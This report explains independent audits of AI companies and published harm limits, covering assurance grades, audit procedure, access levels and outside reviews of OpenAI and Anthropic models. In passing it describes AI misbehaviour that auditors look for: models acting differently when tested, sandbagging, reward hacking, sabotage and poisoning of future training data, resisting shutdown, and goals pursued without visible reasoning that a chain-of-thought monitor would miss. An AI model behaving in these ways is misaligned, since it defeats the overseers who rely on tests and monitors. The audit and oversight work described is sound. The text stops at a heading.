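# Independent audits of AI companies and published limits on acceptable harm

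## What do an audit and a published limit on harm each do?

In an audit, an examiner systematically checks a company or one of its systems against stated criteria or claims and reports a conclusion. Auditors examine company accounts, food factories and aircraft makers, and their conclusions let outsiders rely on things they cannot inspect themselves. In their proposal *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains.

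An auditor needs something to measure a company against, but for many of the harms AI can do, no law or industry standard sets a numerical limit. A company can set its own by publicly stating how much of a particular harm it will accept, how it measures that harm, and what it will do if the measurement exceeds the limit. Such a statement can be called an "acceptable-impact standard", though this is not an established term. The terms used in the literature are "risk thresholds", "risk tolerance" and "risk acceptance criteria".

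In a hypothetical case, a company runs a chatbot that many people use for companionship and advice. Some of them are thinking of suicide, and they often say so indirectly, by mentioning that they have found a new home for the dog or by thanking the chatbot for everything. Usually the chatbot detects these signs and directs the user to help. Sometimes it misses them and continues the conversation as usual.

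### Evaluation, verification, assessment, audit

An evaluation is a test that measures what a system can do or tends to do, such as feeding the chatbot a thousand test conversations and counting the misses. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true. If the company says that every new version passes a crisis test before release, someone asks for the records of the last six releases. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" to cover both activities, whether rigorous or casual. An audit may include evaluations and verifications, but it also judges the findings against a criterion, which is the rule, claim or number that the company (the auditee) has to meet. Assurance is the degree of confidence that the audit's conclusion gives to people who did not take part.

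Many writers use these words interchangeably, and this has practical consequences. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), gives the example of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Some companies use it to discover harms that nobody foresaw, which calls for a wide range of testers who are free to choose their own methods. Others use it to check whether a known safeguard works, which calls for specialists and a fixed protocol. A company that commissions one kind of red-teaming but advertises the other misleads its readers, perhaps unintentionally.

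### Who does the examining

The usual classification comes from product testing. In *Conformity Assessment Basics*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, the first party is the supplier, the second party is the purchaser or user, and a third party is an independent body with no interest in dealings between the two. The chatbot company is a first party when it tests its own product, and a hospital group that tests the chatbot before offering it to patients is a second party.

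Papers disagree on how to classify an outside firm that the chatbot company hires. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives as an example of third-party work the human rights assessment of Facebook's presence in Myanmar, for which Facebook hired a non-profit organisation. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classifies all of a developer's contractors, including the big accounting firms, as second parties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired outsider an "external" auditor and reserves "third party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the audited company has not hired. The label on a report therefore tells readers little unless they also know who hired the examiner and on what terms.

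*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) offers a more workable test. An auditor is independent if it has no contract with the company it audits, or if the company pays it only for the audit and rigorous safeguards prevent conflicts of interest. A third party in this sense is neither the company nor its customer and has no stake in the result. Whether a fee creates such a stake in practice is an empirical question.

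### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants grade their conclusions by how much work supports them. The IAASB, the board that writes auditing standards for the profession, defines two grades in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). This international standard covers checks of things other than past financial results, such as sustainability reports.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to "an acceptably low level" and then directly gives an opinion that the company's reported figure is correct. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of error and gives a weaker conclusion, typically that it found nothing to suggest the figure is materially wrong.

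Limited and reasonable assurance differ in the work the auditor does. If the chatbot company publishes a miss rate, an auditor giving limited assurance might interview the safety team, compare quarterly totals and ask the company to explain any odd jump. An auditor giving reasonable assurance would rely more on testing the company's internal controls and on evidence from outside the company. For example, the auditor could draw a fresh sample of conversations and have independent clinicians mark them again.

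Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, because auditors work from samples, use judgment throughout, and rely on much evidence that is persuasive but not conclusive. The IAASB does not attach a percentage to either grade, and it allows limited assurance to range from just above trivial to just below reasonable assurance. Because that range is so wide, a limited-assurance report has to summarise what the auditor did, and a reader who skips the summary learns little from the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a four-step scale for AI companies that builds on the accountants' two grades.

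### Fixed criteria and open-ended searches

Lam and colleagues describe a "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider determines whether a system meets a set of public requirements. Each requirement must be precise enough for the auditor to form an unambiguous opinion on it from obtainable evidence. "The chatbot responds appropriately to users in distress" would be too vague. A sufficiently precise requirement, though it might have other faults, would be "In at least 99 of 100 conversations that two clinicians have marked as a crisis, the chatbot offers a crisis line within two replies."

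The choice of criterion can decide the result. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction. One examiner might count complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases within three months, and they could reach different answers about the same customers. Under the IAASB's rules, criteria should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and vague descriptions of expectations don't qualify. A rule that is too vague for reasonable assurance is also too vague for limited assurance, the lower grade.

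An open-ended search starts without a fixed list of faults and produces a set of problems, perhaps in order of importance, with no pass or fail. Strictly speaking, it is not an audit by itself, though AI auditors do a lot of it. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, call checks of compliance with well-defined rules the ideal, but judge them inappropriate for many areas of AI safety because the standards are still emerging. They therefore count tests for dangerous capabilities as part of auditing. RTAU (2021), a British government unit on responsible technology, had earlier also noted that people had not agreed on the standards AI systems should meet or on what an AI audit should cover.

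Audit standards can also become outdated quickly. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) observe that within a year ChatGPT acquired a new underlying model and the ability to read and make images. A test written for the original product would have missed most of what the later one could do. They conclude that fixed standards can do harm, and they call for a standing board to keep revising them. Lam and colleagues, however, want standardised criteria because without them auditors work inconsistently and readers cannot compare the results.

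Both worries are sound, and they apply at different stages. Bogen places assessments on a spectrum from exploratory to specific and finds exploratory ones most useful for new or general-purpose technology, whose harms people do not yet understand. As the risks become familiar, the questions can narrow. For example, an exploratory search might discover that the chatbot handles a single alarming message well but misses a user's decline over several weeks. No test of single messages would have found that problem, but once it is known, a criterion can cover it. Bogen also notes that open-ended searches give examiners so much latitude that a company running its own can avoid the topics most awkward for its product, then cite the exercise as proof of diligence.

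### Why each is weak alone

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 test conversations in which clinicians agree that the user is in danger, and the chatbot misses 30. The auditor can be very sure of the count but still unable to say whether a 3 percent miss rate is good enough. The company may say that last year's version missed 80, while a bereaved parent may say that if 50,000 people in crisis talk to the chatbot each month, and the test reflects real use, 1,500 of them get no help. Both have the arithmetic right. The IAASB says that without suitable criteria, any conclusion is "open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding."

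The auditor could instead check the company against its own claims, but a company can protect itself by claiming very little. Brundage and colleagues imagine a company that says only that it thought about safety before release. Verifying that claim would reveal little. They want auditors to judge a company against laws and industry best practice as well as its own claims, which helps to the extent that those laws and practices are specific.

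Without an audit, a published limit is a promise that outsiders can't check. Suppose the company announces that its chatbot will miss no more than 1 percent of crises, and that it will suspend long personal conversations if the rate goes higher. Only the company knows the rate. It also decides which conversations count as a crisis, which replies count as a miss and which version to test. These choices can make the figure look good without anyone lying. For example, a test set full of users who state their intentions openly is easier than one full of users who hint, and a team with a release date has a reason to prefer the easier one. Brundage and colleagues describe this pressure on safety staff inside AI companies to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early.

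If an audit finds 30 misses in 1,000 and the published limit is 10, the company has breached its limit and has already said how it will respond. Bogen recommends that evaluators define the acceptable range before they run the test, since anyone who sets it afterwards can choose a limit that the result just meets. A number alone does not make a limit checkable, and some harms cannot be counted as misses. For catastrophes, companies often set a capability threshold instead, which is a limit on what a model can do.

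Even with both an audit and a published limit, 1 percent may be the wrong limit. An auditor can truthfully confirm that a company has kept to a limit that is far too high.

### The harms in question

Brundage and colleagues sort the harms that an audit should cover into four kinds. In misuse, someone deliberately uses a system for fraud, a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon. Unintended behaviour means that a system does something neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting critical files. Biased outputs also count, such as discrimination by a hiring tool. Security failures include the theft of users' data or of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The fourth kind, which they call "emergent social phenomena", is harm that arises from how people use the system, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, psychosis that its conversations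 help to bring on, and self-harm.

They tested the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms linked to AI. It covered every incident except those that involved narrower systems, such as self-driving cars, and those that did no serious damage, such as invented citations in a textbook. This is decent evidence that the list covers everyday harms, but much weaker evidence that it covers catastrophes, because past incidents cannot show which future ones it leaves out.

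The kinds of harm overlap. The chatbot that fails to notice that a user is suicidal has malfunctioned, and the harm also comes from the user's trust in it. Brundage and colleagues exclude slow changes to society as a whole, such as the loss of skills when people rely on machines to think for them, and cover only harms directly traceable to a company's actions or failures to act. A published limit has the same restriction, because a company can only promise to stay below a level of harm that can be attributed to it.

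### From biased algorithms to whole companies

Manheim and colleagues date standards for auditing computer systems to at least the 1990s, and Mökander's *Auditing of AI* (2023) points to older models in financial accounting, safety engineering and the social sciences. But academics, journalists and campaigners did much of the early work on AI, testing products from outside for bias in areas such as hiring, policing and tenant screening. Raji and colleagues recount that the US government's regular test of face recognition overlooked demographic differences for years, until the Gender Shades audit by a campaign group, the Algorithmic Justice League. The government's testers then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. Attention then spread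 to general-purpose models, as outside testers red-teamed OpenAI's GPT-4 and British and American government institutes began testing new models before release. By January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were arguing that auditors should examine the whole company, because a sound finding about its best-known product can mislead if the company is running a riskier version internally. They wrote that auditing of that depth did not yet exist. In September 2026 CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* described proposals ranging from audits of particular uses to outside examiners stationed inside AI companies.

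## How is an audit of an AI company carried out?

Audits follow much the same order whether the auditor spends three weeks testing one chatbot or several months inside a company. The auditor and the company first agree on what to examine, sign a contract and settle what the auditor can access. The auditor then studies records, interviews staff and runs tests, shows the company a draft, issues a report and later checks whether the company acted on it. Brundage and colleagues adapted this sequence from audits in other industries, but AI companies and outside examiners still negotiate most details case by case. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, so more of these negotiations will follow.

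AI companies and their auditors usually keep the terms of an audit secret. But Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published its terms for a six-week examination of OpenAI's internal tests in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The examination starts in December 2026. Transluce calls it an assessment, and it is much narrower than an audit of a whole company, but the terms show who decides what at each step.

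### Scope and criteria

The auditor first decides which harms, systems and parts of the company to examine. For the companionship chatbot, a narrow scope would cover only the current public version and its replies to suicidal users. A wider scope would add the versions that business customers use, the people who decide when a new version is ready, and the handling of complaints. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor of a frontier developer to examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Hardware matters because a company that cannot account for its computing power may be training or running a large model the auditor doesn't know about.

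The auditor also chooses the criteria. Brundage and colleagues recommend that experts write additional criteria where laws, industry practice and the company's own promises are too vague, as they often are for frontier AI. They also recommend that the auditor set the questions, measures and pass mark in advance, as scientists do when they pre-register a study.

The company has a great deal of influence over the audit's scope, because it knows which of its systems are riskiest and the auditor does not. It can steer the auditor towards its safest product. The auditor is better protected if it has the right to widen the scope when it finds something unexpected. Transluce's audit of OpenAI covers the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. It does not cover, for example, how well OpenAI protects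 its model weights from theft.

### Contract and confidentiality

The company and the auditor sign a contract that sets out what the auditor may examine, how to store it, what the auditor may publish and what happens if either side breaks the terms. Some standardisation has begun. OpenAI has shared some of the confidentiality and publication terms it uses with outside testers. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published a minimum standard, AEF-1, under which evaluators choose their own methods, disclose conflicts of interest and refuse any payment that depends on the result.

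AI companies have secrets to protect, including model weights, training data and details that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting them with two practices used in company mergers. A clean room is an isolated space, physical or digital, that sensitive material never leaves. A clean team is a group of people who may see the material but take no part in decisions where that access could create a conflict of interest. The lead auditor can also divide the work so that no single person sees everything.

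The contract also affects legal risk. A small audit firm may fear that a large developer will sue if a critical report drives customers away, so it may refuse to audit the riskiest systems, where an audit would be most useful. Brundage and colleagues favour narrow legal protection for auditors who follow accepted practice, but warn that a careless version could leave neither the auditor nor the developer liable when someone is harmed.

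Under the Transluce agreement, OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. In a dispute, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly, which is valuable because executives have an interest in the outcome. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also names Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR as participants in the same programme, and lists dispute resolution and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

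### Four kinds of access

With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to a system and read its outputs. That is enough to measure how often the chatbot fails to recognize that a user is suicidal in 1,000 test conversations. An auditor with only the company's published documents would have to rely on the company's own account.

Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the system produces its answers. The auditor might see the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it replies, or the probabilities it assigns to alternative words. When the chatbot misses a crisis, the written reasoning can help show whether it failed to detect the signs or detected them but carried on as usual. The reply looks the same in both cases, but the company would need to fix different things. However, models do not always write down what drives their answers.

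White-box access gives the auditor the model's architecture, its weights and its full activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it runs. Suppose the auditor suspects that the chatbot behaves better when a conversation looks like a test. The auditor can search for an internal pattern that tracks whether a conversation looks like a test, suppress it and see whether the miss rate rises. The model's outputs and written reasoning alone could not confirm or rule out the suspicion, because they might never mention the test.

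"Outside-the-box" access covers material other than the model's inner workings, such as training data, source code, logs and internal documents. It also includes "helpful-only" versions of a model, which have few or no safety restrictions and so show what it could do if its safeguards failed. An auditor could learn from release records, but not from the model's weights, whether an earlier version of the chatbot failed the company's own crisis test and, if so, who approved its release anyway.

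White-box access includes everything in gray-box access, which in turn includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate, so a company can share internal documents and still withhold the weights. Transluce's staff, for example, will see raw chains of thought from a handful of models, transcripts from earlier training and testing, and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). The published list does not include weights.

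When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access and rarely had more than a few weeks for their work. Some companies also slowed testing greatly with low query limits, updated the model partway through, or switched to a weaker version at busy times without telling anyone.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues for going much further in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says that outsiders who see only the finished model can miss dangers that arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and that they learn little about the company's monitoring. Anthropic has since moved in this direction, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like" access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates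 frontier models. OpenAI's chief executive had promised something similar, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the resulting pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The company usually decides what the auditor can access. Transluce can request more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as auditors in other fields do.

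Auditors need to keep some of their test material secret, because a company that sees it can prepare its next model for the tests. A secure test environment can hide the test questions from the company while also hiding the model from the auditor. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

### Records and interviews

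For much of an audit, the auditor compares what a company says it does with what it did. To verify that each release of the chatbot passed its crisis test, the auditor would want the test results, the sign-off and the emails about it. Interviews then help show whether the person who signed had the time and authority to say no.

The company decides which documents to offer first, and it can coach its staff. In a quick audit, the auditor may have little evidence beyond managers' signed statements. In a longer audit, the auditor has time to check those statements against records. Where deliberate concealment is a concern, Brundage and colleagues recommend randomly sampling the logs, comparing public documents with private ones, and giving employees a protected way to report problems.

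Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues built a prototype procedure for this kind of work at Carnegie Mellon University and described it in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). They call it "assurance" and reserve "audit" for a more punitive check of a system's results, usually after release. Their procedure covers the results and the process that led to them, and an examiner can use it while a system is still in development.

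The examiner starts with a responsibility matrix, a grid that shows what each group should do at each stage, from deciding whether the system is worth building to monitoring it in use. The groups include leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the communities that the system affects. The examiner uses an interview protocol with questions for each group to find out whether its members met their responsibilities. For the chatbot, the interviews might reveal that the clinicians who were supposed to define a crisis never saw the test conversations.

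The examiner then uses the maturity matrix, a rubric that describes good practice at every stage, to judge both the company's process and the quality of its output. The evidence includes data, models and experimental results as well as the interviews. The examiner writes up the findings and recommendations for improvement in a standard report template, which borrows from business accounting.

Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two real systems: a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts with experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They concluded that the procedure was usable in both organisations and could identify problems specific to each system. They learned that examiners need some flexibility and that the timing of the work matters.

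This evidence is thin because the people who designed the procedure also ran both trials, and the experts gave only their impressions of it. Neither exercise shows whether an unconnected auditor would find the same problems. Kim and colleagues assume that a better process tends to produce a better system, and acknowledge that they have not tested this. They also define a third party loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system, which could include a colleague from another department.

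### Testing

An auditor can check the company's tests or devise new ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, divides outside assessments into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The outside auditor may rerun a test, especially if its result was surprising or close to a limit. For example, a test in which the chatbot missed 9 crises in 1,000 would be worth rerunning if the limit were 10. Reruns can expose coding mistakes, biased scoring, or results that change when a question is slightly reworded. However, a model can answer the same question differently each time, so the numbers may not match exactly even when nobody has made a mistake.

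The outsider may instead review the design of a test. An exam on disease-causing microbes, for example, might measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. A design review can catch that flaw, but not a bug in the software that ran the exam. In a holistic review, the outsider follows the argument from the test results to the company's conclusion and looks for steps that the evidence does not support.

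To check whether a safety claim is robust, the outside auditor tests it with different methods, including deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards. This can reveal a flaw shared by all the company's tests. For example, if every test user in the company's scripts states the danger openly, rerunning the scripts will reproduce the good result, but new conversations in which users only hint at the danger may produce a worse one.

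In supplementation, outside specialists design tests or provide extra staff where the company lacks expertise, such as in highly specialised or classified subjects. This may improve the company's testing, but it is not an audit, because the outsiders are helping to do the work an auditor would judge.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous capability threshold, and that models near or past one might also benefit from independent methods. This saves effort, but the company's own tests are often the main evidence of how far a model is from the threshold. If those tests are poor, a dangerous model may get only the lighter check.

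Results also depend on the setup around a model, which OpenAI calls the "harness". OpenAI explains that the harness can change how a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. If the auditor tests the chatbot without the memory feature that real users have, the auditor may learn little about a decline that unfolds over several weeks. OpenAI recommends that reports state which claim the test setup was meant to examine.

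The company supplies the model, so it could supply one that differs from the public version, by mistake or on purpose. To check for this, the auditor can compare the statistical signatures of the two models. The company may also see the test questions and train its next model on them, and Brundage and colleagues found that companies often declined to promise that they wouldn't. Auditors can hide distinctive strings of text, known as canaries, among the questions, which may later help them detect whether a model was trained on the test.

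### The draft and the company's reply

Before publishing its report, the auditor shows the company a draft. The company can correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. This makes reports fairer and more accurate, but it also gives the company a chance to bargain over their contents.

Suppose the draft counts 12 misses in 1,000 conversations, against a limit of 1 percent. The company argues that clinicians wrongly marked three of the missed conversations as crises. If the clinicians agree, the auditor should accept the correction, which leaves 9 misses in 997 conversations, and the chatbot passes. If the company instead proposes a narrower definition of a crisis, the auditor should refuse, because the two sides settled the definition before the test. The company has no reason to point out errors in its own favour, so the auditor should also recheck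 some of the conversations that the chatbot passed.

Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the company's objections and the auditor's answers, and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration so that they do not delay the report. Companies may also repair a fault before the report appears. That helps users, but readers still need to know the fault existed, because it is evidence about the company's own checks.

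### The public and confidential reports

An audit report should state what the auditor examined, what the auditor left out and why, and how much assurance the conclusion provides. It should also explain the reasoning, note any reservations and recommend fixes. If a company denied access to something, the auditor should list that among the exclusions.

Brundage and colleagues propose different versions of the audit report for different readers. The company's board, senior executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report. Other staff and government bodies could get a lightly redacted copy. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. That statement is important when the company writes the summary, because a summary can mislead by what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true.

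Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI will see it in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce's staff will have access to at least one such model. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of Apollo's own work at OpenAI.

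### Follow-up

After the report, the auditor checks whether the company has made the recommended fixes. If the chatbot had missed indirect signs of distress, the auditor would test it on new conversations to see whether it has improved. Retesting it on the original conversations might not show this, because the company may have used them to fix the chatbot.

A favourable conclusion can go out of date within days, because companies often change a model's instructions, filters and tools without changing its name. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to apply only to a stated model version, safety settings and form of release, and to lapse when these change in a way that matters. They would review things that change slowly, such as company governance, once or twice a year, add a review after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the model's day-to-day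 behaviour.

Many assessments describe a system at a single moment and have no follow-up. Nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review, and unless the auditor has monitoring tools, the company decides when to disclose a change. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine these choices about time, access and methods into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table gives the main features of each level and how feasible they thought it was in January 2026.

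| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Feasible when proposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, with chains of thought and output probabilities; some internal documents; managers' signed statements | The auditor's own capability tests; limited red-teaming; document review; interviews with key staff | Yes, with early pilots complete |
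| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems, with safeguards removable; samples of logs and training data; safety cases; decision records; staff across several departments | Repeating some company tests; extensive red-teaming; checks for deliberate underperformance; comparing policy with practice | Expected by early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed computing records; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Not yet; possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
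| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; weights and training data; short-notice visits to facilities | Hardware verification; several independent audit teams; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | No; possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

The two lower levels differ mainly in how far the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value and can find glaring problems. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can detect sloppiness or cherry-picked test results, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-3 auditor could uncover most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases, such as checking compliance with an international agreement, in which the auditor must assume that a well-resourced company or country will cheat if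 it can.

Brundage and colleagues guess, with much uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their scale ranks audits by effort and access. They based it largely on practice in other industries and do not measure how many faults auditors find at each level.

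No audit published by early December 2026 appears to carry the AAL-2 label, but some recent arrangements meet some of its requirements. Transluce will have gray-box access and internal documents, but six weeks is too short. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, which is long enough, but they will concentrate on whether models try to subvert human control. AAL-2 also requires a broader look at the company's practices. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic could come closer if it extends to decision records and to staff outside the safety team.

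## What have outside reviews of leading AI developers found?

Outside reviewers have usually agreed with leading AI companies that their models posed little risk of catastrophe, but have often found weaknesses in the companies' arguments. OpenAI and Anthropic have each changed tests or rewritten reports as a result. None of these reviews was a full audit of a company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels, as the highest level reached in current practice.

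### Tests before release

AI companies most often give outside evaluators access to a nearly finished model for a few weeks before release. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the terms of this access using company documents and a survey of the companies. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to it was between two and three weeks.

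| Developer and model | Longest continuous access | Deepest technical access | Tests finished before broad internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Over 2 weeks, at most 3 | A version without safety training or filters | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Over 3 weeks, at most 5 | Black-box queries with safety filters off | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Over 5 weeks | A version without safety training or filters | Yes |
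| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | A version without safety training or filters | Yes |

The institute found no mention of outside tests for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Much of its comparison relies on the companies' own answers. Longer access for evaluators did not always lead to more public information. xAI reported giving the longest access but did not name its evaluators. OpenAI named nine, and one of them, METR, published a full report, which concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, copying itself or sabotaging its developer. But OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-5 widely before the outside tests ended, so the results came too late to inform the decision to use it internally.

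The nine evaluators focused on biological weapons, cyberattacks, deception and ways to bypass the safeguards. The institute lists only Microsoft's red team as testing for psychosocial harms, the category that comes closest to covering a chatbot's mishandling of a suicidal user.

Two of the nine were government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both tested GPT-5's abilities in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and the British institute also tried to bypass its safeguards. The British institute also received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it tested for misaligned behaviour, such as attempts at self-preservation. It changed key features of the test scenarios to see which ones affected the results.

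Government testers have also found faults that a company could fix quickly. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web, and that OpenAI engineers had fixed them within one business day. The British institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. A company can act on such findings more easily than on a general judgment about risk, because it can reproduce the failure and check the fix.

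In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which kept errors down but made the models less useful. A competitor is less independent than a third party because it gains if the other company looks bad, and it may also go easy in the hope of the same treatment. But each company had the expertise to run difficult tests, and neither was judged on tests it had designed itself.

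Outside testers continue to examine new models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both done in partnership with the developer. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts model access and computing credits. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, some testers said they now had days instead of weeks for testing. Testers often had to share one connection with a usage limit, which ruled out large tests.

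### Checking a company's argument

Some outsiders review a company's own tests and reasoning instead of running new tests. OpenAI asked for such a review in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download and modify. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company retrained the models for harmful purposes itself to test whether a malicious user could make them highly capable in areas such as biology or cyberattacks.

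Few organisations outside the big AI companies could have repeated that experiment. The reviewers instead spent several weeks examining OpenAI's methods and test records and recommending improvements. In response, OpenAI changed its retraining procedure and published a list of the recommendations it had adopted, along with its reasons for rejecting the others. Because the reviewers did not run the experiment themselves, they could have missed an error in how OpenAI carried it out.

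METR reviewed a safety argument at Anthropic in more detail. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might contribute to a later catastrophe by acting on their own. They examined nine routes, such as poisoning the training data of future models or sabotaging safety research, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. They argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

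According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review and sample data from its alignment tests. METR interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm in writing the assumptions the report's argument depended on. It also asked whether any employee had acted as a whistleblower about the report or the work behind it. METR has not been able to publish Anthropic's written answers.

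METR agreed that the risk was low on all nine routes. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing out any reasoning about it, and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning could then miss it. METR thought this unlikely in a model of such limited ability, so the objection only slightly lowered its confidence.

Anthropic revised its report while METR was reviewing it. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version listed 3 and 9. Some issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic probably resolved more than the drop in the totals. METR also judged that Anthropic's redactions were small and justified, which readers could not have known from the public report alone.

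In later reviews, METR found more serious weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning. METR (2026) examined a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it found several supporting claims weak without further analysis and noted mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record of public use is reasonable evidence about a released model, but it isn't available to anyone deciding whether to release one.

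In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR accepted the conclusion but found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support it. After both reviews, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR published an assessment of the planned changes alongside its original criticism, so readers can compare Anthropic's argument before and after the review.

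The disagreement in November was more consequential. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But they disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold for automated research, which they thought the models had plausibly already crossed.

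The reviewers also had a private version of Anthropic's report that expressed more doubt than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was a speedup factor just below two, and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with the best estimate but overstated its certainty.

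Most of these reviews are METR's, so their similar conclusions are weaker evidence than the same conclusions from several unconnected reviewers would be.

### Looking inside the companies

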